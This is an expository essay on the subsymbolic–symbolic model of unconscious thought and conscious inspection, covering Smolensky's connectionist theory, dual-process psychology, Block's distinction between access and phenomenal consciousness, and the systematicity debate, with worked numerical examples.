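# Subsymbolic and symbolic processing as a model of unconscious thought and conscious inspection

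## What the model claims and the terms it uses

The subsymbolic–symbolic model is a theory of human thinking from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. According to this theory, a fast process resembling a neural network unconsciously produces candidate thoughts, and a slower process that uses symbols and rules then inspects them consciously. A simple puzzle illustrates the idea. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

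For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once. The essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes one explanation from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for an answer. It takes a few seconds to check that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20 instead of $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used the puzzle in a three-question test of how readily people catch such errors. He noticed that people who got it right had often crossed out "10 cents" next to "5 cents", never the reverse.

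According to the model, different kinds of process produce "10 cents" and the check. Someone who has just solved the puzzle can recite the check line by line but can say little about how "10 cents" came to mind. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a version of this division in the late 1980s, between an "intuitive processor" and a "conscious rule interpreter", and writers later connected it to the psychology of fast and slow thinking. Some thinking has no fast part. Frederick's example is the square root of 19,163, where no number comes to mind and anyone who wants the answer (138.43) has to work through a procedure.

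### Four claims in one

The model bundles together four claims:

- The order claim: people produce candidate thoughts first and inspect them afterwards.
- The format claim: production is subsymbolic, meaning that it consists of numerical activity across many simple units, and inspection is symbolic, meaning that it applies rules to tokens that stand for concepts.
- The awareness claim: production is unconscious and inspection is conscious.
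- The control claim: inspection can reject or correct what production delivered, and so changes the outcome.

One of these claims can be true of a case while the others are false. For example, a bookkeeper might add a column of figures on paper, aware of every step, send off the total, and read over a copy the next day. The order claim is true of her because she inspects the total after producing it. But she produces it consciously and by symbolic rules, and she checks it too late to change anything.

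A mail program can illustrate the format claim. Suppose a neural network sorts messages while a list of written rules runs over the same messages and logs its own results, which nobody uses. The network's processing is subsymbolic and the rules' processing is symbolic. Neither has to finish before the other starts, presumably neither is conscious, and the rules change nothing.

The awareness claim alone would be true of a speaker whose brain built sentences by unconsciously applying grammatical rules, and who heard her own words as she spoke but never corrected any. Cognitive science traditionally assumed that native speakers apply rules unconsciously, an assumption that Smolensky (1988) described and rejected in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*.

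The control claim is harder to isolate, because a correction needs something to correct. The nearest case is probably long division on paper. A student tests each digit as she writes it and sometimes changes it, so her checking affects the answer. But producing the digits and checking them are both conscious, symbolic work, and she checks as she goes instead of inspecting a finished answer.

A laboratory task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason also shows how the order and awareness claims could both be true of a person while the control claim is false. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, since only an A paired with some other number breaks the rule. Around 10% of people choose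 it. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those cards. When asked why, they defend the choice by appealing to the logic of the task, according to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Here the choice plausibly comes first, and the conscious reasoning then justifies it without altering it.

### Symbols, rules and networks

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for a concept and that rules manipulate according to its form. A rule pairs a condition with an action. One that serves for the puzzle is:

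*If X costs D more than Y, then write "price of X = price of Y + D".*

To apply the rule, a person matches its condition to the problem. "Bat" replaces X, "ball" replaces Y and "$1.00" replaces D, so the action gives "price of bat = price of ball + $1.00". If the ball is 10 cents, the bat is $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which doesn't match the stated total, so the person rejects 10 cents. The same steps would work if "bat" and "ball" were nonsense words. Smolensky thinks sciences and legal systems write their knowledge down as explicit statements largely because people can apply such statements without knowing the subject. This lets a novice follow them and lets different people check that they reach the same conclusion.

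A connectionist network has no such tokens to match. It consists of many simple units, each with a numerical activation, and of connections between them, each with a strength or weight. A unit's activation depends on its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the connection from that neighbour. Suppose three units feed a fourth. Their activations are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weights on their connections are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. The weighted sum is

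(0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

A fixed function then converts the sum into the fourth unit's activation. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.6 into about 0.65. If training changed the middle weight from −0.6 to −0.2, the same inputs would give a sum of 0.8 and an activation of about 0.69. A network learns through many small adjustments like this one, and what it has learned is stored in its weights.

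Smolensky calls the activity of a single unit a subsymbol, because it stands for something finer than a concept. His example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built to turn English verbs into their past tenses. The network represents the verb "go" as a large pattern of activity over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, which makes it very hard to put into words. Words mostly stand for concepts, but a weight of 0.5 is a degree of influence between two features that have no everyday names, and each unit takes part in many patterns at once. The weights also shape the pattern of activity that emerges without being part of it. A person whose intuition worked this way could be aware of the answer "10 cents" but unable to describe what produced it.

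The format claim, if true, makes the awareness claim easier to believe but doesn't entail it. A network's output can be reportable, and symbolic rules can run in a system that can't state them, as in most ordinary software.

For Smolensky, the format claim is about whether a complete and exact account of thinking exists at the level of concepts and rules or at the level of units and weights. It cannot be about what each kind of machine can do, because conventional computers and connectionist networks can simulate each other. The claim also depends on what "rule" means. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and therefore need no separate kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, including the arithmetic of a network, and that this is irrelevant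 to whether two mechanisms exist. That seems right, but it means that the format claim has content only if "rule" has the narrow sense of an explicit condition and action applied to symbols.

### Two senses of "conscious"

The meaning of the awareness claim depends on which of two senses of "conscious" it uses. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with seeing red or having a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action and for report. Block does not make report strictly necessary, because he wants chimpanzees to qualify, but he considers it the best practical guide.

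Once "10 cents" has come to mind, it is access-conscious, meaning that the person can say it, write it down or subtract it from something. The steps that led to it are not access-conscious. Whether having the thought also feels like anything is a separate question, and Block's cases suggest that experience and access might occur separately. In one, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for a while. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the opposite case, access without experience, he imagines a patient, apparently unlike any real one, who is blind in part of the visual field but simply finds himself knowing what is there without any visual experience of it.

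Experiments can measure access, but it is doubtful that they can measure phenomenal consciousness apart from access. Phillips (2018) gives a reason in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*. Researchers have to start from clear cases of conscious and unconscious states, which they identify by what people report or deliberately do. Because report and deliberate action are also signs of access, every starting case shows both kinds of consciousness or neither, and more data of the same sort cannot separate them. Phillips examines several experimental designs meant to avoid this problem and finds that each fits both the view that phenomenal consciousness can occur without access and the view that it cannot.

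The distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness is disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, treat access and phenomenal character as two conditions that any conscious state must meet, so that a state with only one of them is unconscious. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that this rules out experience without access by definition, when the dispute is about whether such experience occurs. The awareness claim is compatible with either view if it says only that people cannot report, reason from or deliberately act on the steps by which candidate thoughts arise, but can do all three with the steps of inspection. This version is testable, whereas there is currently no way to test the stronger claim that production involves no experience.

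### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Psychologists who study reasoning make a similar distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processing as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and involves what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from a belief. For example, a person can suppose that the ball costs 10 cents and work out what follows without yet believing it.

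Besides these defining features, Evans and Stanovich list many typical correlates, which often accompany one type or the other but need not. These include fast versus slow, parallel versus serial, associative versus rule-based, and nonconscious versus conscious processing. Consciousness therefore doesn't define either type. They call it a highly problematic basis for the distinction, partly because definitions of consciousness are vague and contested, and partly because both types of processing can have conscious and nonconscious aspects. In the bat-and-ball check, for example, the person is aware of supposing that the ball costs 10 cents, but the sum of $1.10 and 10 cents may simply come to mind, much as the first answer did.

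This is a retreat from the field's earlier terms. Evans's (2008) review, *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, reported that almost all authors contrasted unconscious, rapid processes with conscious, slow ones, and that many implicitly defined consciousness as access to working memory. Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, later proposed a further category, "Type Zero" cognition, to fit consciousness in.

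A psychologist can therefore accept the Type 1/Type 2 distinction and reject the subsymbolic–symbolic model. The model's awareness claim concerns a feature that only correlates with the distinction, and so does its format claim, to the extent that "associative versus rule-based" captures it. Its order and control claims come from a separate commitment to a "default-interventionist" theory, which Evans and Stanovich favour. In this theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not step in. The psychologist Steven Sloman and others prefer a "parallel-competitive" theory, in which both types start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict could be detected, and that working memory is too limited to use on every problem. The disagreement is still open, and a 2026 review,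 *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, presents it as a central debate in the field.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical argument can establish whether the four claims are consistent and whether one of them entails another. It can't establish how brains work.

A computer simulation that combines a network with a set of rules can show that these two kinds of process are enough to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. A good fit doesn't show that people have the same two kinds of process, because a program with only one might fit equally well. It also isn't evidence about awareness unless the modeller assumes that a particular part of the program corresponds to conscious thought.

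Self-reports, such as a scientist's account of an idea that arrived during a walk, record what the person had access to, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence on the awareness claim. They cannot reveal the format of a process the person had no access to. They are also fallible even about conscious reasoning, as the people who defend their choice of cards show.

Experimenters can interfere with one process and leave the other alone. A tight deadline, or a second task that fills working memory, should suppress Type 2 processing. If inspection normally does nothing, answers should stay the same. If the extra burden just makes a problem harder, errors should be spread across different wrong answers. If inspection normally catches one particular intuitive error, that error should become more common. Evans and Stanovich base much of their case on results of this last kind. Such results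 support the control claim directly, but they support the order claim less strongly, because two processes that start together, with the slower one able to determine the answer, would produce the same pattern. Other experiments hide a stimulus or a regularity from participants and look for its effect on behaviour. These test the modest form of the awareness claim, and they are only as good as their method of finding out what participants noticed.

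Engineers have also built AI systems in which a neural network proposes answers and a separate program checks them by rule. The engineers know how the work is divided because they designed the system, and they can remove the checker and measure how performance changes. They can therefore test whether the order, format and control claims describe a workable way of solving problems, though people may use a different one. These systems provide almost no evidence about awareness because, as Mudrik and colleagues note, an AI system could have access to its own internal states without being conscious.

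## Smolensky's theory of an intuitive processor and a conscious rule interpreter

Smolensky set out his theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes articles with other researchers' commentaries and the author's response. He aimed to state a connectionist view of thinking clearly enough for others to assess it. He wrote that he would not argue for its truth, and that a substantial empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away. The article is therefore most useful for its definitions and mechanisms, and contains little evidence about how people think.

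### Shared rules and private skill

Smolensky begins by distinguishing knowledge that a culture shares, such as the explicit statements of sciences and legal systems, from knowledge in one person's head. He uses the name "conscious rule interpreter" for whatever carries out explicit instructions in a person. He describes it as a "virtual machine", a computing term for a machine that exists only as the behaviour of another machine, as when a laptop emulates an old games console. Cultural knowledge is the program, and a person's deliberate rule-following is the machine that runs it. Ordinary computers also carry out explicit instructions one at a time, which in his view is why computer programs have been good models of novices, such as beginners working through physics problems.

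The intuitive processor handles everything people do without consciously applying rules. Smolensky includes perception, practised movement, fluent speech, intuition in problem solving and games, and presumably all animal behaviour. This makes the awareness claim partly true by definition, because anything a person does by consciously following rules belongs to the other processor. How the intuitive processor works is still an open question.

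Smolensky calls the traditional answer, that intuition also follows rules, but unconsciously, the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. It makes a claim about processing, that intuition applies language-like rules one after another, and a claim about meaning, that the symbols in those rules stand for much the same concepts that people consciously use to think about the task. On this view, a physicist who sees an answer at once is running a streamlined version of the rules that a student applies laboriously.

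Smolensky lists some reasons why connectionists rejected this hypothesis. AI programs built on it were too brittle and inflexible to model human expertise. Writing down expert knowledge as rules seemed impractical for many subjects, including common sense. Researchers had learned almost nothing from the hypothesis about how brains represent knowledge. He adds that connectionists did not reject it casually, since three of the five researchers on the advertised programme of a 1986 connectionist symposium in Geneva had been major contributors to the symbolic approach for many years.

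These are good reasons to try something else, but they don't refute the hypothesis. The AI programs may have failed because they had too few rules or the wrong ones, and a brain could run rules that nobody can write down.

### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky's alternative has three parts, the first of which concerns processing. At any moment, the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation specifies how quickly each number changes. The connection weights are the constants in that equation, and another differential equation describes how they change during learning.

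In Smolensky's theory, the concepts that people consciously use correspond to patterns over many units, as in the past-tense network. If each unit instead stood for a whole concept, and each connection recorded how strongly two concepts go together, he thinks the network might explain how quickly people name words but could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Symbolic theories get their power by performing complex operations on symbols with simple meanings. Smolensky's units do only simple arithmetic, so the complexity has to be in the meanings.

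In Smolensky's intuitive processor, a concept varies with its context. In an example he borrows from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves a pattern for coffee that includes features such as "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Starting from "can with coffee" would leave a different pattern. The patterns for coffee overlap enough to have similar effects, whereas the symbol "coffee" is the same wherever it occurs.

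The last part of the hypothesis is that a complete and exact account of intuition is generally tractable only at the level of units and weights. Descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal, or approximate. Smolensky compares the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Newton's laws are indispensable for explaining how everyday objects move, although the objects don't obey them exactly.

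A small network that Smolensky built with Mary Riley illustrates the comparison. It answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a particular resistance increases. Some of its units represent whether the current and each voltage have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others each represent a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law is spread over many of these units rather than stored as a rule. The units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer. Along the way, parts of the answer become fixed in much the same order as a rule-based program would derive them.

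Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always gets the answer right, as if it contained the laws of circuits. With too little time it makes more errors, and given inconsistent information it satisfies as many of the laws as it can. Its builders put in its knowledge by hand, so it isn't evidence about how people learn physics. But it shows that behaviour can conform to rules when no process is applying them. A person's errors, or their behaviour under pressure, are therefore probably better evidence of whether their intuition runs on rules than their correct answers are.

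Several commentators objected that the hypothesis combines two independent questions. The computer scientists Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang pointed out that whether a theory's basic elements are close to conscious concepts has no bearing on whether rules or networks process them. Smolensky agreed that the questions are independent. He described four possible approaches, of which his article compared only two:

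| | Elements stand for conscious concepts | Elements stand for something finer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules manipulate symbols** | Unconscious rule interpretation | Much of theoretical linguistics |
| **Units compute numerically** | Networks with one unit per concept | The subsymbolic hypothesis |

Smolensky set aside the linguists' approach because it is so unconstrained that its symbols can stand for anything and its operations can be as complex as the theorist likes. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it means that evidence against unconscious textbook rules is not automatically evidence for the format claim. Unconscious rules operating on features that nobody has names for would also explain why people can't describe their intuitions.

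The commentators Dietrich and Fields questioned the last part of the hypothesis, arguing that if patterns of activity correspond consistently to concepts, an exact account in terms of concepts must exist in principle. Smolensky replied that his claim was about tractable accounts, which scientists can use to build models and make predictions. He also denied that the correspondence is precise. His reply makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because what counts as tractable depends partly on the mathematics and computers available.

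### How a network could follow a rule

Having explained intuition with networks, Smolensky still had to account for deliberate rule-following. His solution relies on the fact that people can understand sentences. Fluent language is a skill, so according to his theory it belongs to the intuitive processor. A network that had this skill could use it to follow verbal rules. For a rule of the form "if this condition holds, then do this action", the process would run as follows:

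1. Someone states the rule, and the network's language ability encodes the sentence as a pattern of activity. Changes to the weights store the pattern in memory.
2. Later, the network meets a situation in which the condition holds. The part of the pattern that represents the condition becomes active.
3. The memory restores the rest of the pattern, so the whole rule is active again. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, a shorter version of the same account, likens this to an outside instructor stating the rule afresh.
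4. The language ability interprets the part that describes the action, and the network carries it out.
5. The action changes the situation, the new situation brings back another rule, and the cycle repeats.

The memory in step 3 is called content-addressable, because part of an item is enough to retrieve the whole. A toy network with four units shows how this works. Let units 1 and 2 represent the condition and units 3 and 4 the action, and let the rule be the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). To store it, set the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in the pattern. The weight between units 1 and 3 is then 1 × 1 = 1, and the weight between units 2 and 3 is −1 × 1 = −1. Now present only the condition, so that the units start at (1, −1, 0, 0). The weighted sums for the other two units are

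unit 3: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2

unit 4: (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2.

If positive sums switch a unit to 1 and negative sums switch it to −1, the action part becomes (1, −1) and the rule is complete. A real memory would need far more units and would store many rules in the same weights.

Retrieval of this kind always finds the best available match, even if no rule fits the situation well. Smolensky points out that the choice of rule is therefore intuitive. The slow, conscious half of the model thus depends on the fast half at every step, and a person can be fully aware of applying a rule without knowing why it came to mind.

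Step 4 was the weak point in 1988. Smolensky wrote that researchers could not yet build a network that represented and interpreted verbal instructions, and that most existing networks did not use rules at all. Today's language models are neural networks that follow written instructions, so the general idea is workable, but we can't conclude from this that human brains do it in these five steps.

### What practice changes

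Following a rule repeatedly produces examples of the task, and the network can learn from them. Eventually the weights lead straight from the input to the correct output, and the network finishes the task before the slower rule-following process has retrieved its first rule. After moderate practice, the direct connections act before some of the rules can be retrieved, but the network still has to look up the others.

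Smolensky distinguishes S-knowledge from P-knowledge. S-knowledge consists of stored rules that the network retrieves and applies one at a time. P-knowledge consists of connections that satisfy many constraints in parallel. A beginner in a foreign language who has memorised one rule about word order and another about verb endings must apply them in turn, while a native speaker meets both requirements at once, along with thousands of others. Both kinds of knowledge are stored in connection weights. In S-knowledge the connections restore a sentence that someone must then interpret, while in P-knowledge they produce the behaviour directly.

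S-knowledge is quick to acquire, since repeating a rule is usually enough to store it, at least temporarily. P-knowledge takes long experience, because the network must tune each constraint to work alongside all the others in many contexts. This tuning also makes P-knowledge sensitive to context in a way that explicit rules are not. Smolensky's example is children who say "went" correctly when very young and later start saying "goed". A child who had stored the rule "the past tense of *go* is *went*" would have no obvious reason to lose it. But in Rumelhart and McClelland's network, the connections that produce "went" were tuned when the child knew few verbs, many of them irregular. As the child learns more regular verbs, strong connections develop that favour "-ed", and the old connections are too weak to produce "went" until further practice adjusts them.

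In this account, learning starts with the conscious process. A novice works out answers by explicit rules, and those answers train the intuition that later replaces the rules. Once someone has partly learned a task, both processes work on it at the same time, and if intuition produces an answer first, no inspection takes place. In Smolensky's theory, the claim that unconscious thought precedes conscious inspection therefore applies only when a person has enough intuition to suggest an answer and a reason to check it.

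### Which activity becomes conscious

Smolensky also linked network activity to consciousness. In the 1987 paper he suggested that patterns of activity that stay stable for relatively long periods, on the order of 100 milliseconds, determine the contents of consciousness. In the 1988 article he made the more cautious claim that the contents of consciousness reflect only patterns that extend over large regions of the network and last for a relatively long time. He gave no figure in milliseconds there, and he said that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so some large, stable patterns may be unconscious.

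This would explain why expertise feels effortless. To apply a verbal rule, the network must keep the rule active while interpreting it, so the rule lasts long enough to become conscious. Practised connections lead from input to output without forming a comparably stable pattern. By the same reasoning, "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle persists long enough for someone to say it, but the activity that led to it is too brief or too scattered to become conscious.

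The hypothesis is better suited to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. A pattern would plausibly have to persist before a person could report it or use it in reasoning. Smolensky writes of the loss of "conscious phenomenology" with practice, but he doesn't explain why a pattern lasting 100 milliseconds should feel like something when a shorter one doesn't. The only support his article gives for the hypothesis is its fit with how practice seems to change experience, and it includes no direct measurements of brain activity.

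Smolensky thinks that conscious rule-following goes step by step because people can follow only one verbal instruction at a time, and that nothing in the architecture of the network requires it. The rules can also be in any non-verbal notation that a person knows how to interpret. For example, a musician can play a tune by consciously following a memorised sequence of pitches. Since pianists learn to read several notes at once, Smolensky suggests that they might consciously apply several musical rules at the same time, so the slow process need not be strictly serial.

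### Writing a proof

Smolensky comes closest to the full subsymbolic–symbolic model in a passage about mathematics. He imagines a system that combines both kinds of processing to construct a proof. The intuitive processor generates goals and possible steps, and the rule interpreter checks that each step follows strict rules of inference. A purely symbolic program would have to search through the possible steps one by one, which intuition makes unnecessary.

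For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a person might intuitively think of writing the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1. They can then use the rules of algebra to check that the sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2 = 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. If they had thought of 2*a* + 1 for both numbers, the check would have shown that the argument covered only equal numbers.

The order, format, awareness and control claims all hold in this example. But Smolensky presents it as something an integrated system could do in principle, and gives no data on mathematicians. The division of labour also suits proofs unusually well, because mathematics has exact rules for what counts as a valid step. People have no such rules for checking a hunch about whether to trust a stranger or which of two essays is better written.

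Smolensky mentions that checking might also help a network learn. When a network makes a mistake, its trainer can supply the correct answer but not the rule it broke, so training has to attribute the error to all the network's connections. He thinks it quite plausible that identifying the violated rule would greatly reduce the amount of training needed. Inspection could then improve later intuitions as well as correct the present one.

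### One system described in two ways

Smolensky rejects the natural conclusion that the mind contains a neural network attached to a separate rule-following program. He raises four questions about this design. How would the two parts communicate, given that one uses numbers and the other symbols? How would the combination change as intuition develops and takes over from conscious rules? How would it explain the mistakes people make when applying rules, for instance in logic? And how would it help explain how brains follow rules?

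He answers all four by proposing that the rule interpreter is itself built from the network. Communication is easy because rules and intuitions are both patterns of activity in the same units. Development happens as practice with rules trains the connections. He says less about mistakes, but we would expect them if an imprecise memory retrieves the rules and a language skill interprets them. About brains, he claims only that networks resemble them more closely than symbolic programs do. He lists several differences between the two, including that networks lack spatial layout and have much simpler signals.

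In his response to the commentaries, Smolensky called the two-part design "cohabitation" and described it as a symbolic computer with connectionist attachments that perform certain low-level tasks. Some later researchers used this design anyway, including Ron Sun, whose program Clarion has separate implicit and explicit levels.

Smolensky thinks that production and inspection are both subsymbolic at the level of units and weights. They differ in how well a symbolic description fits them. Such a description is nearly exact for conscious rule-following but only rough for intuition. The claim that production and inspection differ in format therefore needs this qualification when it is attributed to him.

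The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine thought this position unstable. If symbolic structure helps to explain what a network does, they argued, then the network is one way of implementing a symbolic system. If it doesn't, then symbolic explanations of thought are "fantasy", even when they predict the right behaviour. Smolensky replied that an approximate theory can explain things. When a lower-level theory implies that a higher-level one is approximately true in certain conditions, scientists can use the higher-level theory to explain what happens in those conditions, as they do with Newton's laws. His reply shows that a middle position is coherent. Whether it is true of the mind depends on whether networks can reproduce the systematic, structured side of thought without just implementing a symbolic program. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn denied that they can.

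Much of Smolensky's later work was about this problem. In 1990 he published tensor product representation, a method for representing symbolic structures in networks. It gives one pattern to each symbol and another to each position a symbol can occupy, multiplies each symbol's pattern by the pattern for its position, and adds the results. Suppose the symbols are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), and the positions are first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). Multiplying every number in A by every number in "first" gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and doing the same with B and "second" gives (1, −1, −1, 1). The string AB is their sum, (2, 0, 0, 2). The string BA is (2, 0, 0, −2), so the network can distinguish the two orders.

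The network can also recover the parts. To find the first symbol of AB, it takes the numbers in pairs, (2, 0) and (0, 2), multiplies each pair by the pattern for "first", adds the products within each pair, and halves each sum. This gives (1, 1), the pattern for A. No single unit stands for A or for "first", but the network still represents which symbol goes where. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), Smolensky described how networks using such patterns can compute a class of symbolic functions, including ones that apply repeatedly to their own results. This work strengthens his case that a network can do what a rule interpreter does. It is a mathematical result about what networks can compute, so it doesn't establish that brains use this method.

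### Sloman's two systems of reasoning

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, brought a similar pairing into the psychology of reasoning. Researchers had long disputed whether people think through networks of associations or by manipulating symbols in sequence, and he proposed that they do both. When working out change at a cash register, for example, people sometimes find that the answer comes to mind immediately and sometimes have to do the arithmetic they were taught in school. He acknowledged that existing versions of the distinction were generally inconsistent with one another, and that nobody had found a psychologically plausible way to integrate the two kinds of computation.

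In Sloman's version, one system is associative, and its computations reflect similarity and closeness in time. The other is rule-based and works on symbolic structures that have logical content and variables. Both can produce answers to the same problem simultaneously. The rule-based system can suppress the associative one but cannot completely inhibit it.

Sloman compared his distinction to Smolensky's, but he changed it in ways that affect all four claims. Smolensky's two processors are one network described at two levels, whereas Sloman proposes two systems that can give conflicting answers. Because these systems can work at the same time, his theory doesn't need the order claim. He weakens the awareness claim by allowing that rule-based processing can be unconscious. He also makes the control claim a matter of degree, because people may still find an answer appealing after they reject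 it.

Sloman's main evidence is that people can apparently believe two contradictory answers at the same time. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 80–90% choose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable. Participants often accept this explanation and still feel drawn to their original answer. Sloman attributes this attraction to the associative system, which matches Linda to a stereotype, and the acceptance to the rule-based system.

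Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, objected that this distinction merges several others that don't line up. Sloman assigned soft constraints, which other constraints can override, to the associative system, and hard constraints to the rule-based one. But some systems use soft constraints and also follow rules. Their example is the Bayesian belief network, which links explicit propositions by probabilities. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is

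(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The link between rain and wet grass is soft, because learning that someone had left a sprinkler on would lower the probability of rain. Yet the system reaches its answer by applying an explicit rule of probability to symbols such as "rain". Gigerenzer and Regier also noted that solving the Linda problem correctly requires applying one rule only once, although rule-based reasoning is supposed to be sequential.

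They had further doubts about the evidence from contradictory beliefs. Citing other studies, they reported that about 30–40% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is *not* active in the feminist movement, and on that reading the popular answer can be correct. People are also torn between two answers to the three doors problem, which is based on a television game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching wins two times out of three if the host knows where the prize is and always reveals a goat, but it makes no difference if he opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat. Each answer is right on its own assumptions, so the conflict can be explained without two reasoning systems.

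The bat-and-ball puzzle is better evidence than either of these, because no reasonable reading makes 10 cents correct. But it most clearly shows one answer replacing another. To show that someone believes both at once, an experimenter would have to rule out switching back and forth between them.

Smolensky's account partly avoids the objection about soft constraints. He already thought of some networks as performing statistical inference, so he had no reason to treat probability as a sign of rule-following. A belief network with a node for "rain" isn't subsymbolic in his sense, however soft its links are, because "rain" is a concept that people consciously use. The objection therefore weakens Sloman's broad distinction more than Smolensky's narrower one, though the narrower one is harder to test on people, because their answers don't show how fine-grained the elements of their processing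 are.

Gigerenzer and Regier suggested that Sloman choose one precise definition and keep to it. They proposed counting an inference as associative only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. In a 2002 book chapter, *Two Systems of Reasoning*, Sloman still described two minds that don't always agree, and still distinguished associative links from rules applied to symbols. Others gave up the long lists of paired properties. According to *The dual-process turn* (2016), Evans, Stanovich and the philosopher Peter Carruthers abandoned the distinction between System 1 and System 2 in response to the criticism that the listed properties don't always occur together. This led to Evans and Stanovich's definition in terms of autonomy and working memory, which avoids the problem of telling associations from rules but no longer includes any claim about format.

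Hahn and Chater (1998) reached a related conclusion about rules and similarity in general. Both kinds of theory are so varied that each can fit a wide range of data, so an overall test between them may be impossible. They suggested that experiments may only be able to test particular models of each kind. Testing the subsymbolic–symbolic model in this way requires specifying the network, the rules and how they interact in enough detail to make falsifiable predictions.

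## Theories that pair symbols and consciousness differently

Smolensky's theory links the distinction between unconscious and conscious thinking to the one between network activity and rule-following. Other theorists accept one distinction but draw the other in a different place, or think the two have little to do with each other. Their theories can explain many of the same everyday facts, including how easily "10 cents" comes to mind, without relying on all four of the model's claims.

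### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, the year Smolensky's article appeared, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind cannot be, in its general structure, a connectionist network. They started from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity, and it seems to hold for human thought generally.

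If thoughts are made of symbols, systematicity is easy to explain. The thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, arranged in a structure. Thinking that Mary loves John takes the same symbols and the same kind of structure, so a mind that can think one thought can think the other. But if a network used a single unit for each thought, an engineer could build it with a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

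Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about inference. A symbolic system can infer "A" from "A and B" by a rule about the form of the sentence, so it will do so whatever A and B stand for. A network makes the inference because of the statistics of its training. With different training, it might infer "John went to the shop" from "John and Mary went to the shop" but be unable to make the same inference about Bill and Sue.

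In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. They have no adequate theory of how the mind is built unless they can explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building a symbolic system out of units and weights, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

This objection applies to the half of the format claim about production, and it succeeds only if intuition itself is systematic. People understand "Mary loves John" at once, so it is implausible that they get there from "John loves Mary" by consciously rearranging the words, as a defender of the model might suggest. Smolensky himself assigns fluent language to the intuitive processor.

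His tensor product method is a better reply. Suppose the patterns A and B from the earlier example stand for John and Mary, and the first and second positions stand for the lover and the loved. "John loves Mary" is then (2, 0, 0, 2) and "Mary loves John" is (2, 0, 0, −2). A network that has the patterns needed for one thought also has those needed for the other, and it can get from one to the other in a single step by reversing the sign of the last number. The same step leaves "John loves John", which is (2, 0, 2, 0), unchanged, as it should, since the lover and the loved are the same person.

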